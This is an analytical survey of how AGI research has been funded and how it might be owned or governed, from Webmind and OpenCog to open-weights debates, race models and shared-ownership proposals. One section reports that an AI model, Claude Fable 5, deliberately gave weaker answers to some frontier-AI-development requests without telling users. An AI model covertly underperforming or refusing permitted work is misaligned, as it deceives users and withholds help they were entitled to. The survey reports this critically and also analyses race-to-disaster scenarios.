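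Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, admits that few of the investors understood the project. A partner at the venture firm used to pitch it to others as good party conversation, because they would either become incredibly rich or have been in on an interesting swindle. These investors left the researchers plenty of freedom, at least while the internet boom lasted.

In early 1999 the venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders would accept, because they thought the company should have a larger cash reserve. The founders refused because they expected revenue soon and thought it would be easy to raise more later. Goertzel gives no sign that the founders were protecting their control. The investors turned out to be right, as the company ran short of cash two years later.

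At its largest, Webmind had about 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest and help sell the software, but it pulled out after eight months of negotiation over minor terms. Goertzel's team offered to concede every point and even to change much of Webmind's business to suit the investor. A replacement funding round collapsed when one of its backers got caught up in a minor scandal, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

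A founder with payroll due and no other source of money was willing to concede whatever an investor asked for, and the investor still said no. It's hard to know what those concessions would have included, but any principle about what investors may control is difficult to keep in that position.

### Paying to use one's own design

Goertzel lost rights to his own work in the bankruptcy. Within three months he was seeking money for a new company that would use the same kind of AI to analyse gene and protein data. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) tells potential investors that Webmind's former chief executive and a partner were preparing to buy Webmind's intellectual property. The new company would give whoever owned that property a percentage of its shares in return for permission to use Webmind's designs and code.

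The percentage was still under negotiation, and Goertzel described the talks as friendly. His team needed the designs more than the code, because it was already rewriting the software in a faster language. Even so, Goertzel now had to pay in shares for designs he had developed himself. The new owners would also get the market-prediction software, much of which he had invented, and he expected to have little more to do with it.

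A researcher can lose a design without ever agreeing to an exclusive licence. If the company that owns the design fails, its creditors have good reason to sell the rights to whoever will pay, including someone the researcher would never have chosen. This danger is much more common than an investor gaining lasting dominance, though less dramatic.

Goertzel also set up a nonprofit for people who preferred to donate to pure AI research. He put most of his effort into the company because he thought it would be much easier to fund.

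### Living on consulting

Goertzel and his colleagues also started Novamente in 2001, and its work for paying clients kept the AGI project going. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) lists the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among Novamente's past and current clients, and puts its staff at more than 20. It also describes the company's central software as proprietary, so although Novamente may have had no large investor to satisfy, it wasn't giving its technology away at that point.

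Consulting can help researchers stay independent, since customers don't usually get votes or board seats, but it was too slow for Goertzel. In December 2004 the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, his project's nonprofit arm, appealed for $80,000 to reach its next milestone by the end of 2005. The milestone was an AI that could control a body in a simulated world and communicate with others there. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message about the appeal, Goertzel (2004) said that consulting brought in far too little and that the project needed a small group working on AGI full-time. He attributed his failure to raise much research money to the project's radical nature.

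The $80,000 was modest even by the standards of his own budgets. He later allowed $130,000 a year per person for a team in the United States, and at that rate it would pay one person for about seven months. But in 2001 he had expected $100,000 to employ six engineers in Brazil for six months, and at that rate $80,000 would pay one engineer for about 29 months.

Consulting also influenced what the team built. By 2010 Goertzel estimated that it had implemented perhaps 40% of his design, but mostly the parts useful for Novamente's commercial projects. He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't give you 40% of what a brain can do. Clients had no formal control over the research and probably didn't want any, but they greatly influenced it by deciding what to pay for.

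### The objection in principle

A week after that appeal, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason to avoid investors. Justin Corwin, who worked on AI, had sent an email list an essay about how to explain the economic value of AI to investors. In reply, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people who spend their time persuading venture capitalists start to think about the questions venture capitalists ask, which are about profit. He thought the important question was whether humanity would survive, and that a researcher busy proving that AI could make money would "lose track of the one most important thing."

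Yudkowsky's evidence was Corwin's essay. It discussed a period in which companies would sell gradually improving AI, but never mentioned that an AI might improve itself too quickly for such a period to occur. Yudkowsky thought this omission came from writing with investors in mind. If so, investors can influence a project before they put in any money.

Corwin had anticipated part of the reply. Corwin argued in the essay that AI would take a long time and that a few people with no money were unlikely to build it. Corwin also doubted that the first company to succeed could keep its advantage, because governments might not allow it, other projects might have the same breakthrough, and competitors might steal or copy the software. The last possibility alarmed Yudkowsky because he thought that thieves who couldn't make the technology safe might destroy the world with it.

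Yudkowsky's argument against courting investors is persuasive as a warning about bias, but it applies to other funders too. A nonprofit has to convince donors, who have their own favourite questions. He partly conceded this when he wrote that people who want funding will argue that theirs is the best project, even though the best project may not be good enough.

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes it as a nonprofit research institute studying the safety of AGI. A nonprofit has no shares, so nobody can buy a controlling stake, and it doesn't have to promise anyone a return. These features fit Yudkowsky's reasoning well, though in his message he defends a way of thinking and doesn't explain why the founders chose that legal form. Donors can still get their way by threatening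 to stop giving.

### What anyone actually turned down

Only two people in these stories turned down something specific for reasons of control or principle.

| Who and when | What was on offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, about 1980 | A share in his colleagues' plan to raise venture capital | He started LMI without them, and later lost control of it to venture capitalists |
| Stallman, 1982 | Symbolics's improvements, provided LMI didn't get them | He refused the terms and wrote his own versions |
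| Goertzel, early 1999 | More venture capital than Webmind's founders wanted | They argued for less because they expected revenue soon |
| Goertzel, 2000 to 2001 | Investment from an overseas media company | The investor withdrew, although Webmind offered to concede everything |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Nothing specific | He argued against letting investors' questions guide AI research |

There appears to be no documented case from either period of a researcher refusing a firm offer for exclusive or long-term rights to an AGI design. Some may have done so in private, since failed negotiations rarely leave public records. But few investors then thought AGI was close enough to be worth buying. Goertzel complained in 2010 that an AI expert at a local university would probably tell a potential funder that human-level AI was centuries away. A researcher could therefore promise never to sell exclusive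 rights and lose no money by doing so.

### The case for taking the money

In November 2007, subscribers to an email list about AGI argued over whether venture capital could work for them. Richard Loosemore, who was developing his own approach to AGI, thought that investors wanted proof that a technology would work, which no AGI project could fully provide without first doing the research. He said that investors who insisted on certainty would never get AGI.

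J. Andrew Rogers was impatient with this resistance. He replied that investors put in money to make more of it, and that it was up to researchers to persuade them. Venture capitalists have their own investors, who can sue them for being careless, so they can't bet on very poor odds. Rich individuals can take such bets with their own money, so he considered them a better source of funding for most AGI projects. He also thought that a researcher able to build AGI should be able to solve an easier problem first, sell the result quickly, and use the proceeds to fund AGI without answering to anyone.

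Rogers warned that an investor who hands over a lot of money on a whim usually also gets the power to direct the business on a whim. Some founders hope for investors who ask few questions, expecting to be left alone. Rogers thought they should instead want investors who examine a project closely, because closely examined projects succeed more often and such investors are more likely to help afterwards.

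LMI's history fits this warning fairly well, at least as Greenblatt tells it. Webmind's fits it in another way, because many of its investors had invested on intuition during a boom and few had reason to stay when it ended. The one piece of cautious advice Webmind received from venture capitalists was to keep more money in the bank, and following it might have got the company through its last few months.

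Rogers's plan for independence looks weaker. Goertzel had been trying to pay for AGI with easier commercial work since 1998, first with market prediction and then with consulting, and each product took time and staff that the AGI project needed. Rogers had in mind a quick sale rather than years of client work, which would avoid much of this. But few people can build and sell a valuable company quickly, and most of them don't also have a good design for AGI.

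Choosing a careful investor also does not settle who should own the technology if the project succeeds. Rogers was explaining how to get funding and keep a business alive. An investor with excellent judgment might still use exclusive rights to AGI to shut out everyone else, and would probably do so more effectively than a careless one.

### What doing without investors cost

Stallman gave up the most by choice. He lost most of his working community when he stayed at the lab, then left his job there to start again on a project with no investors. In return, he could still share everything he wrote. Greenblatt gave up less, but LMI's slow start probably helped delay its new machine and so contributed to its losing the lab as a customer.

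Goertzel's projects better show how a shortage of money can hold back AGI research, although he didn't choose to go without it. At Webmind he had 45 people working on AGI at one time. After it closed, a handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians carried on without pay, many while working other jobs. Three years later he was still asking for a small full-time team, and by 2010 he had less than half of his design built.

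Investors' money might not have got Goertzel to AGI. His 2010 budget came to 165 person-years of work. Webmind lasted a little over three years after its first funding, so its team of up to 45 could have put in nearly that much, as much as 145 person-years. By then, Goertzel wrote, the system still ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. He had learned from the attempt and improved the design, so a second try might have gone better. But another $25 million was less likely to produce an AGI that an investor could control than to help him find the design's flaws sooner.

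## The case for publishing the design

Turning investors away protects a design from exclusive control only while its owner stays solvent and keeps refusing. Publishing the design protects it for longer, because once everyone has it, nobody can hold it exclusively, and an investor who buys the company gets no design advantage over its rivals. Supporters of publishing reject the premise that whoever owns advanced AI can keep it from everyone else, because they would give the design away before anyone could buy it.

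### Hibbard's argument

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the case for publishing AI designs in *Open Source AI*, a paper for the first AGI conference in 2008. Hibbard expected machines far more intelligent than people to take every job and enrich their owners. He also expected the rich to buy brain extensions that would eventually leave everyone else unable to follow political debate. He thought stopping a small group from using AI to rule everyone else was just as important as addressing the more commonly pictured danger of AI against humanity.

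Hibbard's remedy starts from the idea of an agent, a person who acts on behalf of others. Voters can't run a government themselves, and shareholders can't run a large company, so they rely on agents. Agents may serve their own interests instead, which is what Hibbard means by corruption. To prevent corruption, people need to know what their agents are doing.

Hibbard argues that AI designers, and the executives and officials who control the money and machines, are agents for all humanity because their work will affect everyone. They never agreed to this role, the law doesn't recognise it, and the stakes make corruption very tempting. He wants the law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents. They would then owe the public transparency, which he thinks includes making the design open source.

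Hibbard also wanted more people to look for mistakes in the design. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people as it improved itself. Hibbard doubted that anyone could, since an AI has to carry out its intentions in a physical world too complicated for such proofs. Without a proof, he thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible examine the design. He also thought that even a proof might contain errors that only open publication would expose.

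Hibbard argues that the objection to publishing the design of a nuclear bomb does not apply to AI, because nuclear weapons are useful only for killing. An elite that used them would destroy some of the economy it lives on and lose its legitimacy, so it has good reason to hold back. Selfish use of AI has neither effect and makes an elite more powerful. The elite could even use its AI to stop anyone else from developing one.

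This is a good argument against trusting the people who hold the secret. But governments keep bomb designs secret mainly because of what outsiders might do with them, and the comparison gives no reason to worry less about outsiders. Hibbard's answer to malicious users is that well-meaning people must build better AI first and use it to stop harmful AI. He expected democratic governments to build it first because they controlled far more technology than any other institution.

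Hibbard also assumed that the defenders would have time. He expected progress to be gradual up to human-level AI, so people would get used to talking computers and household robots and start a serious political debate. He thought years or even decades might then pass before AI improved explosively, because it would have to learn by interacting with the world. Progress has been gradual enough for the public to use chatbots before AGI. But private companies now train the leading models and already use AI to speed up their research, so the defenders may have much less time than Hibbard expected.

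### Whether transparency requires publication

Hibbard moves quickly from arguing for transparency to arguing for open source, but an AI design could be open to scrutiny without being published. An inspector could examine it on the public's behalf, much as shareholders can read a company's accounts without seeing its trade secrets.

*Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 petition by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, called for open development. AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna objected in a reply to Hibbard's (2016) *Getting the word out about the petition*. She agreed that people should know what AI is for and how it works, but thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous.

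*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) used the Volkswagen emissions case to explain why the code should be published as well. Volkswagen said its emissions software did one thing when it did another, and trade secrecy helped it hide the difference. An inspector with full access could also have caught this. The example also suits older software better than current AI, because Volkswagen's trick was in code that a programmer could read, whereas a modern model's behaviour depends on its weights. Publishing the training code alone reveals little about a hidden loyalty, though outsiders who have the weights can at least test the model for one.

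By this time Hibbard thought that only a few institutions would have enough compute for the first human-level AI, and that these early systems would earn money and use it to become even more intelligent. He therefore did not expect openness to produce many equally powerful competitors. He wanted publication to help the public oversee a few large AIs, and he hoped public opinion would become so hostile to secret projects that the best developers would refuse to join them.

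A year later, Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that published algorithms would be of limited use to criminals. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that data rather than algorithms protected a company from competitors, and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only about a year. Hibbard added that governments could detect secret projects by their use of processors and electricity and their need to gather data from the world.

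Hibbard's reply also weakens the argument that publication would spread power. If an algorithm is little help to a criminal who lacks data and compute, it is also little help to an honest outsider who lacks them. Hibbard can accept this, since he wanted oversight more than equality.

Hibbard (2019), in *We Need AI Transparency*, also accepted that national security might justify an exception, but never for a system that interacts with the public. A secret military AI could qualify for this exception, and it may be the system a small group would most want for seizing a state.

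### OpenCog and the distrust of elites

Goertzel, whose company Novamente kept its central software proprietary, co-founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog's software combines several kinds of AI, including neural networks and reasoning with uncertain facts, around a shared store of knowledge. According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), the Singularity Institute helped found the project but later preferred closed development.

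Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt call their preference for openness an intuition. They distrust self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints", and doubt that such a group could keep its work secret. Rivals might take over its leadership, outsiders might seize the work by force, or a member might defect after a quarrel. They had also found that closed projects usually attract less criticism than public ones.

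Goertzel and Pitt took the danger from terrorists seriously, but pointed out that much dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists make little use of it. This seems to be because people who can turn published research into working technology seldom join terrorist groups. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they couldn't measure how much safety this provides. It would provide less if the published technology could do the engineering, because a group would no longer have to recruit an engineer.

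The two also wanted serious work on AGI to begin early, while slow computers would limit its progress and give ethical research time to keep up. They feared that with enough computing power, less scrupulous developers would rush ahead. In one scenario, a team builds an AI to restrain dangerous research while another hurries to launch a self-improving AGI, both using the same open code. Since everyone in this scenario has the design, access to it can't determine which team wins.

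In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) argued that the choice between openness and secrecy depends on what building AGI turns out to require. If it requires one simple trick, a trustworthy group has a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret. If it takes years of combining many different parts, employees will change jobs and the secrets will leak, while a large community can improve parts that no company cares about. He also thought that commercial goals would make even decent developers overlook some risks. He did not claim to have a decisive argument for openness, but he said that his opponents had none for secrecy either.

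Some critics had told Goertzel that large companies would buy any small group that made progress. He replied that some people couldn't be bought, since OpenCog's developers were too idealistic and OpenAI's backers were already rich. But he warned on his website that OpenAI had made no long-term commitment to openness. In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider.

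### Why Goertzel objected to Microsoft's money

In *What’s So Disturbing about Microsoft’s OpenAI Investment?* (2019), Goertzel worried that Microsoft would put profit ahead of the public's benefit in the many small decisions about which uses of AI to pursue and which to put off. He didn't accuse the company of planning anything monstrous, and he thought it might well turn down a lucrative chance to build killer robots.

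He preferred the arrangement behind Linux, an operating system that no company owns. Firms such as Red Hat make money from products built on top of it. He thought OpenAI had moved its core research into the part of the organisation that sells products.

Even so, Goertzel understood why OpenAI took the money. A team with a tenth or a hundredth of its rivals' funding is at a clear disadvantage unless it has a fundamentally better method, and OpenAI was using much the same methods as Google. He also conceded that "open source is not good enough". Most AI algorithms were already public, but few people could do much with them without large amounts of data and money for servers.

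Goertzel's answer was SingularityNET, a network whose participants can govern data and computing together using a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. This may settle who controls the machines that members contribute, but someone still has to buy them. Goertzel thought building such a network would probably be much harder than getting a billion dollars from Microsoft.

Goertzel's plan makes more sense if AGI needs a new kind of design and large amounts of compute stop helping. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), he says that the benefits of extra compute have already flattened over the last two generations of models. METR's finding that models are improving faster than before is evidence against this claim, although better methods, rather than extra compute, may explain some of the improvement.

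### A design that needs little compute

The Thousand Brains Project, which is developing a brain-inspired AI system called Monty, has so far avoided this difficulty. Viviane Clay writes in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* that Monty doesn't need the prohibitive amounts of money and compute that large language models do. The project publishes its source code and training data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software.

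Clay's team thinks it is unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay with one well-meaning owner. The team expects malicious people to get hold of it anyway, so it would rather let everyone look for flaws and develop defences. The team also publishes recordings of research meetings long before the ideas reach the software, partly to give policymakers a head start.

Publishing code doesn't stop another company from patenting a related method and suing the people who use it. Numenta, the company whose research Monty is based on, has pledged not to assert its own patents on that work. The project plans to keep patenting new findings and adding those patents to the pledge, so that it can use them to defend the software's users. This closes a route to exclusive control that an open licence on the code might leave open.

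A reader posting as "ash" said that people had heard the same reasoning about face recognition and open language models, but only those with the most resources had adopted them. Ash thought robotics would be worse, because anyone can rent an expensive server for a couple of hundred dollars an hour, but hardly anyone can get access to a factory and its supply chain. Clay agreed that many applications would require robots that not everyone could obtain. So even a design that runs on modest computers may mostly benefit whoever owns the other equipment it needs.

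### The Anthropic episode

In June 2026 the argument moved from designs that might one day be sold to models already in use. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the 319-page safety document disclosed a limit on the model's help with frontier AI development. The model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests, such as those about building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

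Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explains that the restriction remained, but the model would now tell users when it refused or passed them to a weaker model.

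Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He expected this to advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic's worry about careless rivals was serious, but the company also stood to gain from its own rule.

Publishing the weights, unlike publishing the design, would have helped the researchers who wanted to use the finished model, because a developer can't secretly weaken a copy that runs on someone else's machine. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Brooks similarly argues for open models, warning that closed ones could leave people "unable to meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control" the digital services they use.

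### A research commons

The episode helped prompt *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. Konwinski was less troubled by Anthropic's decision than by the company's assumption that it had the right to make it. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness regardless of the risks. But he thinks good intentions can't replace a system of government, and that safety depends on many researchers being free to find mistakes.

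Konwinski proposes a research commons, an institution where scientists from many organisations could use frontier-scale compute and the best models without joining a private lab. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. His proposal goes well beyond publishing a design because he recognises that the cost of frontier models almost entirely excludes universities.

He admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, and hopes that a smaller budget will push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook. He says little about who would decide which projects get the machines. Those people would have some of the power he objects to, though a public body could at least be required to explain its choices and hear appeals.

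Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, supports open AI more bluntly. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes his speech supporting it at the United Nations' Open Source Week. At the VivaTech conference, he compared opponents of open AI to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Konwinski compares open AI to the internet, which grew quickly because anyone could build on its open rules without asking permission.

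Both comparisons leave out the cost of taking part. A printer needed a press and some paper, and a new website can follow the internet's rules for almost nothing.

### What publication leaves with the owner

Publication can spread more or less power, depending on what a developer releases. In the podcast episode *Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET*, Goertzel and the hosts discuss why open weights may not be enough when outsiders lack the training data and compute.

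| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Study the method and look for errors in it | Training data, and compute to train a model |
| The weights | Run, test and adapt the model, and keep using it if the developer changes its mind | Compute to run it, and the training methods and data to build its successor |
| The design, weights and training data | Check how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it | Compute to train and run it |

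Outsiders can often rent enough compute to run a model. Training a new frontier model is much more expensive, so people with open weights can become independent users without becoming serious competitors.

Publication can even help the leader. Suppose a closed company has ten times as much compute as an open lab, and what each can achieve depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its design. The open lab then finds a method that triples efficiency. Keeping the method secret would reduce the company's advantage from 10 times to about 3.3 times, but publishing it would let the company adopt the method and regain its original advantage.

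If the company makes the discovery instead, secrecy raises its lead to 30, while publication keeps it at 10. Publication therefore limits a lead most when the leader publishes, but the leader has the strongest commercial reason to keep its discoveries secret. An open lab's publications still help everyone in absolute terms, which might be enough for defence or public oversight, but they don't necessarily narrow the lab's gap with the leader.

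### When companies stop publishing

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023 after weekly arguments among its leaders. LeCun pressed for release, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed. Many start-ups built on the model. According to French Tech Journal, Meta has since become much more closed, and Chinese labs now make the leading open models.

Meta couldn't take back the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, but it had no duty to give them the next model. These users were in much the same position as the MIT lab with its shared Lisp machine software.

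Goertzel concludes that if a single faction can capture the infrastructure for AGI, one almost certainly will. For his new organisation, OpenBGI, he proposes a foundation with irrevocable control over the mission and the open-source code, and a separate business to sell products. This structure might keep the code open even after the founders left or changed their minds, but it couldn't guarantee the money for the compute to train the next version.

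## The case for a few developers, privately or publicly owned

Anything a developer publishes to help careful researchers also reaches careless ones. Some people think this is more dangerous than exclusive control and want only a few developers to have the technology. Those few could become too powerful, which raises the question of who should own and oversee them.

### Careful and careless builders

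In 2004 Yudkowsky already feared that thieves might destroy the world with an AI they couldn't make safe. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied a similar worry to open publication in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay about the newly founded OpenAI. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who wants to spend years testing an AI before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who would win a fair race by skipping the tests. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr. Good and get far ahead. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its work before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

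This story holds only if a safe AI takes longer to build than an unsafe one, and if AI, once it is about as capable as people, improves too fast for anyone to respond. Hibbard expected that stage to last years or decades, which is partly why he still wanted to publish. Dr. Amoral also needs a great deal of compute, so if Dr. Good published only the design, few besides big companies and states could now do what Amoral does.

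In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument more general. He separates the control problem, which is getting an AI to do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is getting the people who have it to use it for the common good. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, which makes the race between them closer and, he thinks, the control problem harder.

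Suppose a developer needs six more months to make an otherwise finished AI safe. With a year's lead it can take the time, but with only a month's lead it would be overtaken by a less careful rival. Similarly, if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, the leader can use it only if no rival is close.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

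### What openness does to power

Bostrom accepts that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will capture all the benefits of AI, but he doubts that openness always spreads power. Complete secrecy favours large organisations, because each group has to make every discovery itself. With openness, a small group could take everything the others have published, add the last missing idea, and win the race. This would require many computers already powerful enough to run the result. If computing power is the scarce resource, openness favours whoever was already rich or in government.

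Present costs fit the second case better. In that case, publishing the algorithms would prevent a surprise takeover by an unknown lab, but it would leave power with the companies and states that can afford the machines. Someone who trusts existing governments more than AI companies might prefer that outcome.

Several AIs won't necessarily act as checks on one another either. If their developers all build on the same published code, the AIs may share a flaw and fail together.

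Bostrom does value outside scrutiny, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether your AI is safe than about what it can do. He therefore wants developers to publish their safety methods, goals and forms of governance, even if they keep the code secret. He also considers publishing code early and stopping when the technology becomes dangerous. This would keep many of the early benefits, but a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't committed to sharing anything. Meta, for example, became more closed after people had built on its open models.

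### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the race as a game. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins safely, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

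Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *g*, which gives the runner-up an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *g*/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *g*/*e*, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

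With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

Extra teams raise the risk by narrowing the gap between the top two. When capability is random, the top two of ten teams are usually closer together than two teams in a field of only two. The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to 1 (a narrow range) or from 0 to 4 (a wide range).

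| Teams | Narrow range, enmity 0.5 | Narrow range, enmity 1 | Wide range, enmity 0.5 | Wide range, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 27% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% | 44% | 65% |

Risk rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when the teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. These directions matter more than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows how to measure enmity or safety on these scales.

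Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A leading team that is unsure of its position has less reason to cut safety to exactly the level that keeps it ahead. This is a reason not to publish test results, as well as code, although governments need some of this information to oversee developers.

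### Which assumptions matter

The game ends when the first team finishes, which assumes that the first AI is powerful enough to determine what happens next. If it isn't, a careless team that finishes later can still cause the disaster despite the leader's caution. The case for a few developers therefore relies on much the same premise as the fear of a dominant actor, that being first brings an enormous advantage. People who doubt that premise have less reason to fear a race or a dominant winner.

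The race model also assumes that safety work slows a developer down. Developers would do some safety work in any race because it improves the product, since customers don't want an AI system that ignores instructions. The race model covers only the remaining work, such as months of testing that no customer would notice.

Nobody in the game can make a deal or enforce a rule. But if a government could require a safety level of 0.9 from every team, it would cut the risk to 10% or less, however many teams there were. Reducing the number of developers is most useful when governments can't enforce such a rule, perhaps because some developers are abroad.

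The risk also depends on enmity between teams, which is easier to overlook than the number of teams. Developers may cut corners partly because they fear what a rival would do after winning. If so, making the winner less threatening would reduce the risk without removing any competitors. In the example with a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 removed the risk entirely. Who owns and controls the winner would then matter for safety as well as politics.

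Three proposals would change this in different ways.

| Proposal | Who gets the profits | Who decides what to build | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with shareholders worldwide | Anyone who buys shares | The company's board and executives | The host government, and possibly a group of other countries |
| A partnership of the US, its allies and AI companies | Companies and investors, with benefits for the allies | The US government | Nobody formally, but allies can withdraw |
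| Public ownership of half of each large US AI company | The American public and the remaining shareholders | Each company's board, with public directors | A federal commission |

### One company with many owners

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes giving people who might lose the race to build AGI a share in the winner. In the single-company version, a publicly traded company called AGI Corp sells shares to individuals, funds and governments worldwide. Rivals of the United States may also buy them, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government helps the company stay ahead through subsidies, limits on competitors' access to chips, and permission to buy those competitors despite antitrust law. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, and doesn't choose between the two.

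Foreigners won't rely on shares in AGI Corp that the US government might seize, so the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other countries could seize them if the United States broke these promises. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries digital keys. American data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages, so a large enough group could halt them but no single country could.

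This would require the company and the host government to agree, so either could refuse to build something dangerous. In a fully nationalised project, the government would need no one else's agreement.

Bostrom also thinks the arrangement would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and foreigners had none, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. People too poor to buy shares would still have almost no influence of their own.

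These figures describe ownership of stock, not votes. Bostrom imagines classes of shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes, and suggests that founders might get the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1% of the stock in such shares and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. They could keep a majority with about a thousandth of the stock. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders have good reason to resist that.

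Even with equal votes, much of the power would go to fund managers. Bostrom notes that three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the large US companies that make up the S&P 500. He compares them to elected representatives, who also exercise power on other people's behalf. But most savers have no vote on who runs their fund, unlike voters, who can remove a representative.

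Critics of the plan have raised several objections:

- It would make founders and early investors extraordinarily rich, even if they increased the danger by joining the race. Governments could tax them more, though not so heavily that investors stopped trusting their property rights.
- Foreign governments may not believe American promises, especially when a new president could break them.
- A temporary arrangement might become permanent, because the most valuable company in history would be very good at defending its own structure.
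- The plan has no special protection against a company that tries to seize power, beyond ordinary government oversight and its own internal checks.

The last objection is the most serious because if a company can gain power over the state, the state's veto may fail when it is most needed. Bostrom also admits that ordinary regulation could not keep up if AI advanced very quickly, and much would then depend on the values and competence of whoever was in charge. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company or holding regular meetings with senior officials. Shareholders in other countries would have little part in decisions made that quickly.

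His general defence is that the realistic alternatives are no better, since a privately held company or a national project could also seize power, and either would give foreigners less reason to cooperate. This is a fair reason to prefer wide shareholding to those two, but a weaker one for helping a single company absorb its competitors. The version with several companies would keep most of the benefits of shared ownership without creating a monopoly, though the race between them would be closer.

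### A partnership led by the US government

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would give government the leading role. The United States would pool money with the big AI and chip companies and with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield bases the plan on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which allies shared costs under American leadership, though he admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

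The reason for pooling is cost. If the trends he describes continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre using five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. He says the case for the partnership would be much weaker if progress came to depend less on compute.

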